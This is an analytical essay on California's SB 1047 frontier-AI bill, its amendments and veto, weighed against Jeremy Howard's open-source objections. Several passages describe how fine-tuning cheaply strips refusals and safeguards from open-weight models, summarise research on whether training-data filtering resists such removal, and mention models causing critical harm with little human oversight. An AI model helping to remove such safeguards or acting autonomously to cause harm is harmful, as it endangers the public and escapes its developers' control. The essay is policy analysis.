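# SB 1047's amendments and veto, measured against Jeremy Howard's open-source objections

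## What SB 1047 proposed and what Howard objected to

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, whether a person misused the model or the model acted on its own. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored it. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Much of the debate over the bill concerned open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and alter. Most people in the debate called these models "open source".

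The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that reached the governor, placed its duties on anyone who trained a "covered model". Until 2027, that chiefly meant a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) at a computing cost above $100 million. The bill addressed "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused either by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or by a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted.

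Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and tampering, be able to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, how those tests accounted for later modification of the model, and the conditions for a shutdown. Before using the model for anything beyond training and evaluation, or making it available to the public, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. The bill also required yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours, and the state Attorney General would enforce it.

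Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024 as the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024); by mid-April, "Systems" had become "Models". LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists ten amended versions, from 20 March to 22 August. The Senate approved the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Amendments followed in June and July, with a larger round in August that the bill's supporters outlined in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, and CalMatters' legislative tracking page, *SB 1047*, lists it as failed.

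### The April letter

Jeremy Howard is the chief executive of Answer.AI, an AI research and development lab, and wrote fastai, a widely used library for training models. He also co-wrote the paper that introduced the three-stage training method that he says all of today's language models are based on. On 29 April 2024, he sent the bill's authors a letter titled *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, which he marked as a personal submission and not an official Answer.AI statement.

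The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was current at the time. Howard tied most of his objections to particular sections of it, which makes them easy to check against later drafts.

| Howard's objection | Section he cited | What the April text provided |
|---|---|---|
| "Covered model" is so broad that it catches low-risk open models | 22602(f) | Any model above 10^26 FLOP, or one with enough computing behind it to be expected to match such a model on common benchmarks |
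| Makers of general-purpose tools become liable for what other people do with them | None | Developers had to guard against dangerous abilities, including those that appear only after outside experts modify the model |
| Shutdown, reporting and "covered guidance" duties weigh most on open-source developers | 22603(b) | A shutdown capability, a detailed safety protocol, and compliance with federal and state guidance and industry best practice |
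| Penalties chill research | 22606(a) | Civil penalties, which the Attorney General could seek in court |
| Fees keep small firms out | 11547.6(c)(11) | A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could charge fees |

Howard's most important objection concerned liability. He argued that the maker of a model, like the maker of a word processor, calculator or web browser, cannot ensure that nobody ever does harm with it. If makers were liable for that harm, he said, only large companies with well-funded legal teams would make such tools. He added that less open development would mean less outside scrutiny, and so less safety.

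Parts of Howard's letter are loosely argued. He warned that the broad definition could "inadvertently criminalize" well-meaning developers, but the only crime the April text covered was perjury, for a false certification to the state. Its other penalties were civil. He also did not explain in any detail why a duty to manage risk should stop anyone from publishing a model. He proposed regulating applications in high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, rather than regulating development.

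### Release and deployment

Howard (2024) supplied the missing explanation seven weeks later, on 17 June, in *What policy makers need to know about AI*. His argument depends on the difference between release and deployment, two words that the bill used without defining. He uses *release* to mean making a model's weights and code available to others, free or for money, and *deployment* to mean running a system that uses the model, such as ChatGPT or a paid programming interface, for outside customers or inside the company. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly deployed their models and seldom released anything comparable to their best ones, so a law aimed at release would barely affect them. It would instead affect developers like Meta, whose Llama 3 70B was then among the strongest open models.

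Howard began his argument by printing the first ten weights of Llama 3 70B, small decimals such as 0.0005 and −0.0016, and pointing out that they do nothing on their own. The code that uses them runs to fewer than 300 lines and mostly multiplies lists of numbers together. Training starts with random weights, then repeatedly runs text through the calculation, compares the output with a target (usually the next word) and adjusts the weights to bring the two closer. Howard saw no danger in any of this that would call for a shutdown switch before training starts. The one exception he allowed was that a developer may connect a half-trained model's inputs and outputs to outside systems, but he said that this is already a deployment and that a rule on internal deployment would cover it.

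Howard argued that harm comes only when someone builds a system around a model and its outputs affect something. A system can have filters, monitoring and human review, but a bare model cannot, because whoever holds the weights can alter them. Fine-tuning, which means further training from existing weights, costs a tiny fraction of the original training, and Howard held that a few hours of it on one modest computer can completely change any model's behaviour. His example was a Chinese model that an outside group had retrained to stop repeating the Chinese government's positions. He concluded that if a developer must show a model to be safe before release, and anyone can cheaply retrain it for any purpose afterwards, the developer can never meet the requirement and the model "can't be released at all".

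Howard's point about fine-tuning is stronger than his point that weights are inert. The bill also covered harms that a model *enables*, and inert weights can enable a great deal of harm, as blueprints can. He is right that a determined user can remove a developer's built-in refusals by fine-tuning, but it doesn't follow that every model could then help someone kill thousands of people. That depends on the model's capabilities, which vary and which a developer can at least try to measure.

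### What counts as an "artificial intelligence model"

In contrast to his other objections, Howard also thought that the bill as written covered almost no large models. The version he read, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) as of 5 June, defined an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". The first phase of training, which uses more than 99 percent of the computing, produces a base model that has only learned to predict missing words. Howard argued that such a model influences no environment and so falls outside the definition. He thought the fine-tuned models that people use would not be covered either, because fine-tuning accounts for little of the computing behind them.

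Howard argued that the bill, read literally, would not cover the models it was meant to regulate. If the drafters fixed this by deleting the words about influencing environments, the bill would cover base models. The argument about release would then apply, and open frontier models would end. He recommended instead changing "model" to "system" throughout, counting the computing behind every model in a system, and regulating only deployment.

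Two days later, according to Howard (2024) in *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047*, the Assembly's privacy committee told him that the wording came from another bill, AB 2885, which was meant to give "artificial intelligence" one meaning across California law. He found that every definition behind the wording described a system. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, supports this finding. In it, the staff set out definitions of an "AI system" from the US standards agency NIST, the OECD and the European Union, and combined them into one definition of "artificial intelligence". By 16 April, SB 1047 used the combined definition for "artificial intelligence model". The bill's March text already had the same mismatch, since it defined a model as a "machine-based system".

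Howard was right about where the definition came from, but it is more doubtful that base models fell outside it. The OECD and EU definitions both list "predictions" and "content" as examples of outputs that can influence an environment, and a base model's next-word predictions fit that description. The Senate committee left such examples out of its combined definition because it thought them unnecessary. The same analysis quotes a draft definition from California's privacy regulator that names large language models as an example of artificial intelligence. The 5 June text also defined weights, fine-tuning and open-source models, which would be odd in a law that did not cover models. A court would not have needed the "very broad and creative interpretation" that Howard thought necessary to apply the law to base models.

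The legislature changed the wording anyway. The summary in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), prepared for the hearing of 18 June, applied the definition to "artificial intelligence", while the draft text at the back still applied it to "artificial intelligence model". The final bill followed the summary, using almost the same words to define "artificial intelligence" alone and giving "artificial intelligence model" no definition of its own. A covered model is still "an artificial intelligence model" above certain thresholds, and a weight is a number "in an artificial intelligence model" that training adjusts. One could still argue that the word "system" limits the whole phrase, but that case would be hard to make.

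The drafters kept the words about influencing environments, as Howard had urged, but moved them to where they no longer had the effect he valued. The final bill regulated models and explicitly listed release among the ways a developer might enable a harm. By Howard's reasoning, this was the bad option of the two.

There is little reason to credit his posts with the change. The committee's summary used the new wording in an analysis for a hearing held the day before he published his discovery. AB 2885 was also going to attach the same definition to the same term across state law, in language that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection traced to the OECD. Aligning SB 1047 with that bill would be enough to explain the edit. According to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 2885*, AB 2885 became law on 28 September, a day before the veto of SB 1047.

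### Assurance and certainty

The privacy committee's June analysis is also the fullest official defence of the bill from that stage. Its staff wrote that the requirements "are not onerous". They applied only to models built with more than $100 million of computing. The risk assessments resembled national and international guidelines, and procedures that the big developers already claimed to follow. Developers needed a shutdown capability only for models they themselves controlled, so the copies other people downloaded would not contain a kill switch. The bill did not create a licensing regime or ban any model because of its size. It forbade using or releasing a model only where there was an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or massive economic damage. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the hearing, according to a CalMatters transcript.

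This answers much of the April letter well, especially the worry about small firms and hobbyists. It answers the June essay less well, because Howard's claim there concerned the few developers who would cross the threshold and wanted to publish their weights, and assurances about kill switches do not help them. The committee partly agreed with Howard on the point that mattered most to him, since it doubted that a developer could guarantee a model would stay safe through extensive fine-tuning by others.

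The bill's 5 June text, in print when Howard wrote, asked only for "reasonable assurance", which it said "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". A developer who could give reasonable assurance that a model had no hazardous capability, and would not come close to having one, was exempt from most of the duties. A developer who could not was still free to train and publish the model with safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had called the equivalent test in an earlier draft impossible to meet. Senate Judiciary Committee staff expected that most developers would fail it before training, but noted that the bill let them go ahead anyway.

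In his post of 19 June, Howard argued more carefully that no one can "reasonably guarantee" the safety of a model outside a system, which he called a mathematical necessity. The mathematics does show that a developer cannot rule out every later use, but finding out whether a particular model gives real help towards a weapon takes experiments. The 5 June text required developers to run such tests, and it took his point about fine-tuning into account by having outside experts modify the model and try to bring out dangerous abilities. An ability counted only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without such a model, which excludes pens, paper and word processors. If a model showed little dangerous ability in those tests, its developer would have decent grounds for assurance and could release it with open weights.

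The June committee amendments barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can" cause or enable critical harm. That wording is close to Howard's reading, since almost anything can. The final bill says "will cause or materially enable", and by then developers were held to a standard of reasonable care. Howard infers from "no guarantee is possible" that "no release is possible". That does not follow under the June text, and the final text supports it still less.

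A narrower version of his objection holds up. Suppose tests find that a model can give serious help with a biological weapon. A company that keeps the weights private can screen requests, watch for abuse and cut off users, which may reduce the risk to a reasonable level. A company that publishes the weights has no comparable safeguard, because anyone can remove the protections it builds in. The bill could therefore have allowed a company to deploy the model but not to publish its weights. It probably would have ended open release for models of that kind. Wiener wrote in an open letter, which Howard quoted, that open-source developers "are able to comply", but in that case they could have complied only by not publishing.

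Howard accepted that his alternative, a law on deployment, would only stop well-meaning people from causing harm by accident. Such a law binds people who build systems openly and try to obey the rules, but someone who downloads a model's weights to attack a power grid will not file a safety assessment. That limit matters because the Senate committee had described harm "in the hands of malicious actors" as the bill's central concern. Howard saw the choice between central control of powerful models and wide access to them as one of values, and on 19 June he complained that he had not heard any politician or sponsor of the bill admit to making that choice.

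## Which models were covered, and who answered for altered copies

### From "similar capability" to $100 million

Howard had a point in April when he objected that the definition of "covered model" was broad enough to catch low-risk open models. The April text's performance test covered any model likely to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, however little it cost to train. As training methods improved, cheaper and cheaper models would have met the test, and eventually a university group or a small company would have trained one.

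The 5 June text replaced the performance test with the $100 million minimum, calculated at average cloud prices, and a model now had to exceed both that cost and 10^26 FLOP to be covered. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, called this "The Big Flip" in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024) and regretted it. He thought small developers could already avoid the bill's requirements easily, because the earlier text exempted models clearly behind the dangerous frontier. He also expected the price of 10^26 FLOP to fall below $100 million within the year, citing rough estimates by Anthropic's Jack Clark of $70 million, or $110 million on older chips. After that, the dollar figure would determine which models were covered. It would rise only with inflation, while the computing it could buy would grow much faster, so the law would reach fewer models of any given ability each year.

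The state could not have corrected this by regulation. Under the amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed in June, a state body could revise the FLOP figure from 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million. The committee also removed the exemption that Mowshowitz had relied on, so coverage depended only on size and cost. That refutes the charge that the bill covered small open projects, but it does not fully answer Howard, whose complaint was about low-risk models. An expensive model can be low-risk too, and the committee acknowledged that models of 10^26 FLOP might "end up being completely harmless".

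Probably no open-weight model has crossed both lines since, although developers publish too little to be sure. The research group Epoch AI publishes estimates of the computing used to train AI models. For leading open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026, its estimates run from 4.0×10^24 FLOP for a version of DeepSeek-R1 to 5.8×10^24 for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 would have needed about 17 times as much computing to reach the bill's line of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's speculative estimate for OpenAI's closed GPT-5, 6.6×10^25, is also below that line.

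Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights became public in July 2026, is the open-weight model most likely to have come close to the 10^26 FLOP threshold. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as the largest open-weight release up to that time, with 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active for any one token (a word or part of a word). Moonshot did not disclose how many tokens it trained on, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a guide to the model's training from the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. That is over ten times the 13 trillion that the privacy committee quoted from leaked specifications for GPT-4, so K3 is unlikely to have crossed the threshold.

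Another candidate is Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The Decoder reported in *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* that Musk said in 2025 xAI would open Grok 3 in about six months. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3's closed successor, Grok 4, used 5×10^26 FLOP, so Grok 3 may well have been above the computing threshold too.

The performance test in the April text would almost certainly have covered Kimi K2.5. On Epoch AI's capability score, which combines many benchmarks, K2.5 gets 148 and Grok 4 gets 147, although Grok 4 used an estimated 86 times as much computing. K2.5 therefore performs at least as well as anything 10^26 FLOP could have produced in 2024. The June change spared hobbyists, but it also took some of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 out of the bill's reach.

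### Four versions of the fine-tuning rule

Until August, the bill used the same threshold to decide whether someone who fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's duties and whether the original developer still answered for the result.

| Text | When the fine-tuner takes on duties | When the original developer stops answering for the copy |
|---|---|---|
| April | No threshold | No threshold; only an independently trained model falls outside |
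| 5 June | Above 25% of the original computing | At the same point |
| Assembly committee, June | At 3×10^25 FLOP | Above the same figure |
| Final bill, August | At 3×10^25 FLOP, if the cost also exceeds $10 million | Unclear from the wording |

The April text was the worst for anyone who published weights, because someone could have taken an open model and spent more on further training than the original developer had, and the result would still have counted as a derivative. Mowshowitz, who had suggested a similar fix, called the 25 percent rule "The Big Fix". Fine-tuners could apply the rule only if they knew how much computing the original had taken, so the 5 June text required developers who let others fine-tune their models to supply that information.

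The committee's fixed figure simplified the calculation. In August the drafters added the $10 million floor, which no agency could change. They also specified that only a person's own fine-tuning counted toward the threshold. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* says this was because an open model might already have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning before its release.

The retrained Chinese model in Howard's example was a version of Qwen 2, and he put the retraining at about 0.03 percent of the original training time. Qwen 2 was almost certainly too small for the bill to cover, so the table below scales the example up as an illustration, assuming that 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million and that prices stay the same.

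| | Original model of 10^26 FLOP ($100 million) | Original model of 10^27 FLOP ($1 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Howard's 0.03% retuning | 3×10^22 FLOP, $30,000 | 3×10^23 FLOP, $300,000 |
| 25% rule | 2.5×10^25 FLOP, $25 million | 2.5×10^26 FLOP, $250 million |
| Fixed line of 3×10^25 FLOP | $30 million, 30% of the original | $30 million, 3% of the original |

The kind of retuning Howard described is at least 100 times too small to meet any version of the threshold, so none of the changes helped an original developer worried about a $30,000 alteration. The fixed threshold did help the makers of very large models, because someone who retrained a 10^27 FLOP model would become responsible for it after adding 3 percent to its training compute instead of 25 percent.

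At these prices the $10 million floor has no effect, since fine-tuning with 3×10^25 FLOP already costs $30 million. The floor would start to matter if the price of 10^26 FLOP fell below about $33 million, or if the state lowered the fine-tuning threshold below 10^25 FLOP.

The privacy committee's amendments kept original developers responsible for copies that others fine-tuned using up to nearly a third of the original computing power. The committee doubted that developers could guarantee safety under this rule. Its staff compared the 13 trillion tokens reportedly used to train GPT-4 with the roughly 200,000 tokens, or 50 to 100 examples, at which OpenAI said fine-tuning began to change its models' behaviour. The committee responded by letting the state adjust the threshold as evidence came in.

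But a higher threshold spares small fine-tuners from the bill's duties by leaving the original developer answerable for more of what those fine-tuners do, and a lower one does the reverse. The legislature favored the fine-tuners when it set the floor at $10 million.

### The gap in the final definition

In the final bill, a "covered model derivative" could be an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy with changes other than fine-tuning, a copy combined with other software, or a fine-tuned copy. The definition of fine-tuned copies appears to contain a mistake. It covers copies fine-tuned with computing "not exceeding" 3×10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, it excludes any copy whose fine-tuning cost $10 million or less, so Howard's $30,000 version would be neither a covered model nor a derivative of one.

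The June committee text had no dollar figure here, so the problem began when the August amendments added one. The drafters seem to have copied the cost clause from the definition of a covered model, where "exceeds" makes sense, into a definition that needed the opposite.

A court would probably have rejected the literal reading, which would have given Howard much of what he wanted by excluding cheap fine-tunes from the developer's duties towards derivatives. The developer still had to explain in its safety protocol how its tests dealt with "post-training modifications", a term that includes fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, whatever they cost. The original model could also count as having enabled a harm even if the altered copy had no legal status of its own. A fine-tuned copy inside an application is arguably a copy "combined with other software", which would make it a derivative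 after all.

People who explained the bill at the time assumed its intended meaning. In *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), Mowshowitz wrote that fine-tunes costing less than $10 million remained the original developer's responsibility. His commentary on the definitions goes from "covered model" to "critical harm" without quoting the definition for derivatives. In their August overview, the sponsors covered only the fine-tuner's side, writing that a person who spends less than $10 million "has no obligations". Howard wrote his April letter and June posts before the wording existed.

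### Which harms counted, and which copies a developer had to control

Even where the original developer answered for an altered copy, the final bill limited which harms counted. The August amendments changed "enabled" to "materially enabled", and counted a harm only if the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it. For example, according to the sponsors' overview, the original developer is not liable if a criminal makes a safe model dangerous but could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

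This limit excludes trivial contributions, but it would seldom help the developer of a frontier open-weight model. By definition, a covered model costs more than $100 million to train, so few criminals could build their own. If they needed the published weights to cause the harm, publication probably did materially enable it.

The exception for public information also changed. The privacy committee thought the "significantly more difficult" test in the 5 June text was too generous, since it might excuse a robot's stabbing spree on the grounds that its maker could have picked up a knife. The committee replaced the test with an exception for information that was publicly accessible elsewhere. In August the drafters narrowed this to information that an *ordinary person* could reasonably find, so a model that pieced together a weapon recipe from obscure virology papers would not qualify. Of these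 changes, only the word "materially" brought the bill closer to Howard's position.

The limits on shutdown and incident reporting were much more useful to open-source developers. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that requiring developers to build shutdown capabilities into their models would make the models hard to publish. The 5 June text limited the shutdown duty to machines that the developer or a computing-cluster operator controlled. The committee then reworded the duty so that developers could meet it through the hardware they used, and the final bill limited it to training and to copies the developer controlled.

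Similarly, a developer had to report safety incidents only if they affected the covered model or a derivative under its control. The bill classed even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the developer did not have to report what strangers did with downloaded copies outside its control. Mowshowitz accepted that this was the bill's original intent but thought it a real loss for safety. He wrote that "the whole point" is that nobody can shut down a published model.

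These changes almost completely met Howard's April objection to the shutdown and reporting duties. They did not affect the duty he cared about more, which was to take reasonable care before publishing a model. That duty extended to the model's derivatives, with no exception for those outside the developer's control.

### Should the original developer answer for cheap changes?

Howard and Mowshowitz both thought fine-tuning could easily remove a model's safeguards, but they disagreed about who should answer for the result. Howard thought it unreasonable to hold Qwen 2's makers responsible for behaviour that was "totally different" from what they had built. Mowshowitz replied to this kind of argument that a fine-tuner who uses less than a quarter of the original computing power relies on the original developer for most of the work, so that developer should bear the consequences. If any fine-tuning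 ended that responsibility, he argued, a developer could add flimsy protections, publish the weights and disclaim whatever happened once somebody removed them. He thought this amounted to having no rules for open models. He also pointed out that people could already sue a careless developer under existing law, whether its model was open or closed.

The Qwen example fits Mowshowitz's argument better than Howard's. The retrained model could describe the Xinjiang camps in some detail. It probably learned those facts in its original training, along with a habit of not repeating them, rather than from a brief retuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) supports this reading, quoting an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper". If a dangerous ability comes from the expensive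 original training, it is fair to ask the company that did the training to answer for it.

Howard's argument is stronger when the changes are expensive. Suppose a group spends $9 million training an open model on specialist biological data that the original developer had never used. The model's new ability is largely the group's work. Yet on the intended reading of the final bill, the original developer would still have been responsible for the copy, and the group would have had no duties under the bill. The developer could have defended itself by citing the words "materially enabled" and the standard of reasonable care, but it might have had to do so in court.

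### Safeguards in the weights

Howard's claim that developers can build safeguards into systems but not into models was nearly true in 2024. Developers mostly relied on training a finished model to refuse harmful requests or to suppress what it had learned. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, could consistently undo such protections.

O'Brien and colleagues instead tried keeping dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learned it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first used automatic filters to remove documents related to biological threats, which added less than 1 percent to the computing. They measured the effect with a multiple-choice test on harmless topics that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models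 did poorly on this test and showed no loss of ability elsewhere. They resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filters had removed, more than ten times as much as protections added after training could withstand.

Those 300 million tokens are about 0.05 percent of the original training, slightly more than the 0.03 percent in Howard's Qwen example. So for this kind of knowledge, a safeguard can survive roughly the amount of retuning that he said could completely change any model. This result covers only part of the original developer's responsibility under the bill, which extended to fine-tuning hundreds of times larger. The models tested were also small, and filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences the researchers tried could withstand fine-tuning and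 retrieval together.

Moonshot has since tried filtering on a frontier open-weight model, with a weaker result. When it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the company said it had removed hacking-related data from the training text and from the exercises used in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), while keeping general coding skills. Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without these cuts.

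Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the older Kimi K3 scored only 33.3 percent. Most of that increase came despite the filtering, which suggests that a model gets much of its hacking ability from being good at programming. A developer can leave out specialist biology without making a model noticeably worse at other things, but can hardly leave out programming. The 81 percent is also the score of the model as released, and anyone who has the weights can train it further on the material that Moonshot removed. Howard's claim was too sweeping as applied to all models, but it still largely holds for hacking.

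## The regulator, the duty of care and the penalties: the August 2024 changes and the critics' response

The August 2024 amendments also changed which officials would have overseen developers, how careful developers would have had to be, and what penalties they would have faced. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had asked for many of these changes in a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The letter declined to support the bill as it stood (Anthropic, 2024).

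Anthropic objected most to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue for large penalties over an inadequate safety plan even if nothing had gone wrong. It thought this was premature in such a young field. Its leaders had spent months drafting its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic proposed that companies write their own plans and that the state step in before any harm mainly when a company had no plan or lied about it. If a catastrophe happened and a deficient plan had contributed to it, the company would share liability.

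### Where the Frontier Model Division's powers went

In the June text, the Frontier Model Division was a new office in the state's Government Operations Agency. It would have reviewed the certifications of compliance that developers filed each year, advised the Attorney General on possible violations, and charged fees to cover its costs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had also given it the power to reset the computing thresholds from 2027, and to accredit the auditors whom developers would have to hire. The committee acknowledged that the Division would then decide both whom the bill covered and how strictly to enforce it, so it created a five-member Board of Frontier Models to supervise the Division. Anthropic wanted the Division abolished, partly because its officials would have wide latitude and no experience of building frontier models.

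The August amendments did abolish it, and its tasks went to other bodies or disappeared.

| The Division's task in June | What the final bill provided |
|---|---|
| Review yearly certifications | Developers file yearly statements with the Attorney General, who has no specific duty to review them |
| Advise the Attorney General on violations | Nothing |
| Issue safety guidance | The Government Operations Agency does this, with the Board's approval |
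| Reset the computing thresholds | The Agency does this, with the Board's approval |
| Accredit auditors | No accreditation, but the Agency makes binding rules for audits, with the Board's approval |
| Publish anonymized safety reports | Developers publish redacted safety protocols and audit reports themselves |
| Charge fees | Nothing |

The fee power that Howard had singled out in April was therefore gone. The only fees in the California Legislature's final text are the attorney's fees that the state could recover in court. This met his objection in full but made little difference to the small firms he was worried about, because since June only developers of models costing more than $100 million had needed to file certifications and could have faced a filing fee. Howard had also counted audits and legal advice among the costs of compliance, and those remained for the developers the bill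 covered. The final bill did more to address his complaint about ambiguous "covered guidance." It told developers only to "consider" such guidance, whereas the April text had required them to comply with it.

The Board grew from five members to nine but kept only one seat for the open-source community, whose share of the votes fell from a fifth to a ninth. Most of the new seats went to specialists in weapons, AI safety, and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. No member could have a financial interest in a company that the Board regulated, which would probably have excluded anyone working for Meta, the Californian company with the most experience of publishing large models. But the Board had to approve the Agency's rules and guidance before they could take effect, and the Agency had to take account of the open-source community's views when it set thresholds and audit rules.

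Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the bill from the beginning, argued in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that the Division still existed "in all but name". He expected its successors' guidelines to become rules in practice, whatever their legal force. He was slightly wrong about the process, because he said the Board would issue the guidelines, when the Agency would write them and the Board would approve them. But the sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives some support to his main point, since it describes the three tasks that moved to the Agency as the Division's "three most important responsibilities". The amendments did remove a dedicated staff that would have read each developer's paperwork and recommended cases to the Attorney General. Ball was probably also right about the guidelines, because a judge deciding whether a developer had been careful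 would want to know why it had ignored the state's advice.

Anthropic thought the Agency might also gain power more indirectly, by coming to define reasonable care through its audit rules. The Agency could set binding rules for auditors, who had to check whether a developer had met all its safety duties, including the duty to take reasonable care. Developers did not have to follow an auditor's recommendations, but they had to send the Attorney General a copy of the auditor's report.

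### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

The June text required a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The August text required the developer to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing one. This shifted the standard from the result, with the developer vouching for the model, to the developer's conduct. A developer who acted as a reasonable person would have could meet the new standard even if the model caused harm. The sponsors explained that models can behave unexpectedly, that nobody can foresee every harm, and that reasonable care is the most common standard in tort law, the law on compensating people for injuries.

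The final bill listed four things for a court to weigh, none of them conclusive:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer had followed it
- whether the protocol was worse than, similar to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models
- how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm

This change addresses the wording of Howard's 19 June objection that nobody can "reasonably guarantee" the safety of a model outside a system, since the final bill did not require anything like a guarantee. It still required reasonable care to put "appropriate safeguards" in place, and the comparison with other developers could have been difficult for anyone publishing weights. Most developers of comparably powerful models kept their weights private and could monitor their users, so a developer of open-weight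 models would have had to persuade a court that its protocol was as good without those controls.

Ball feared that the result would be "in essence, strict liability", especially for open models. Strict liability holds a developer liable however careful it was, which is nearly the opposite of a reasonable-care standard. The bill's ban on release does give his fear some support, because it applied whenever a model posed an unreasonable risk and did not mention the developer's care. A developer who tested diligently but missed a danger might therefore have violated the ban. A court would probably have judged the risk by what the developer could have known at the time, but the bill did not specify this.

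Other objections to the standard were weaker. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a business coalition asked whether a developer who could not rule out a catastrophe could ever reasonably proceed with a model. A developer could, because ordinary negligence law does not require people to eliminate risk, and the bill forbade only *unreasonable* risk. The coalition also compared developers to engine designers who must guarantee that nobody will misuse an engine and who are "automatically liable" if someone does. The final text required no such guarantee and imposed no automatic liability.

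Ball wrote that critical harms included giving precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, which he thought users could trick nearly any existing model into doing. But such instructions counted only if they resulted in mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. He also complained that the bill didn't account for safety measures that might make a model perform worse, though courts usually consider a precaution's drawbacks when deciding whether it was careless to omit it.

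### Perjury, penalties and the remedies that remained

Until August, the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Opponents emphasized this provision. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, the startup accelerator Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail just for failing to anticipate how people might misuse their software. But a perjury conviction would have required them to knowingly make a false statement. The final bill replaced the certification with a "statement of compliance", signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, and dropped the reference to perjury. The sponsors said that the bill now created no new criminal liability, though existing law on filing false documents with a public agency still applied. Even the Chamber's coalition acknowledged this change.

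The statement still had to assess the risk that following the safety protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm. Ball called the statement a mandatory letter in which open developers would have to admit that their models were less secure than closed ones, and he expected others to use it against them. An honest statement about a dangerous open-weight model would indeed have to mention that anyone could remove its safeguards. That is useful information for the state, and closed developers had to describe their own weaknesses too.

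The amendments also narrowed the civil penalties. From 2026, a developer who broke the bill's safety rules could face one only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be a critical harm. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for any later one. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, that would have been $10 million and then $30 million. The June text applied the same percentages to the whole cost of developing the model apart from labour, which would usually have been larger.

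These limits applied only to civil penalties. The Attorney General could also seek damages, for which the bill set no maximum, and punitive damages. If a violation led to a cyberattack that caused $500 million in harm, the damages could have been many times the penalty. Howard had cited civil penalties in April as a threat to research. The August text largely removed the risk of a fine for a paperwork failure that hurt nobody, but it did much less for a developer worried about a catastrophe involving its published model.

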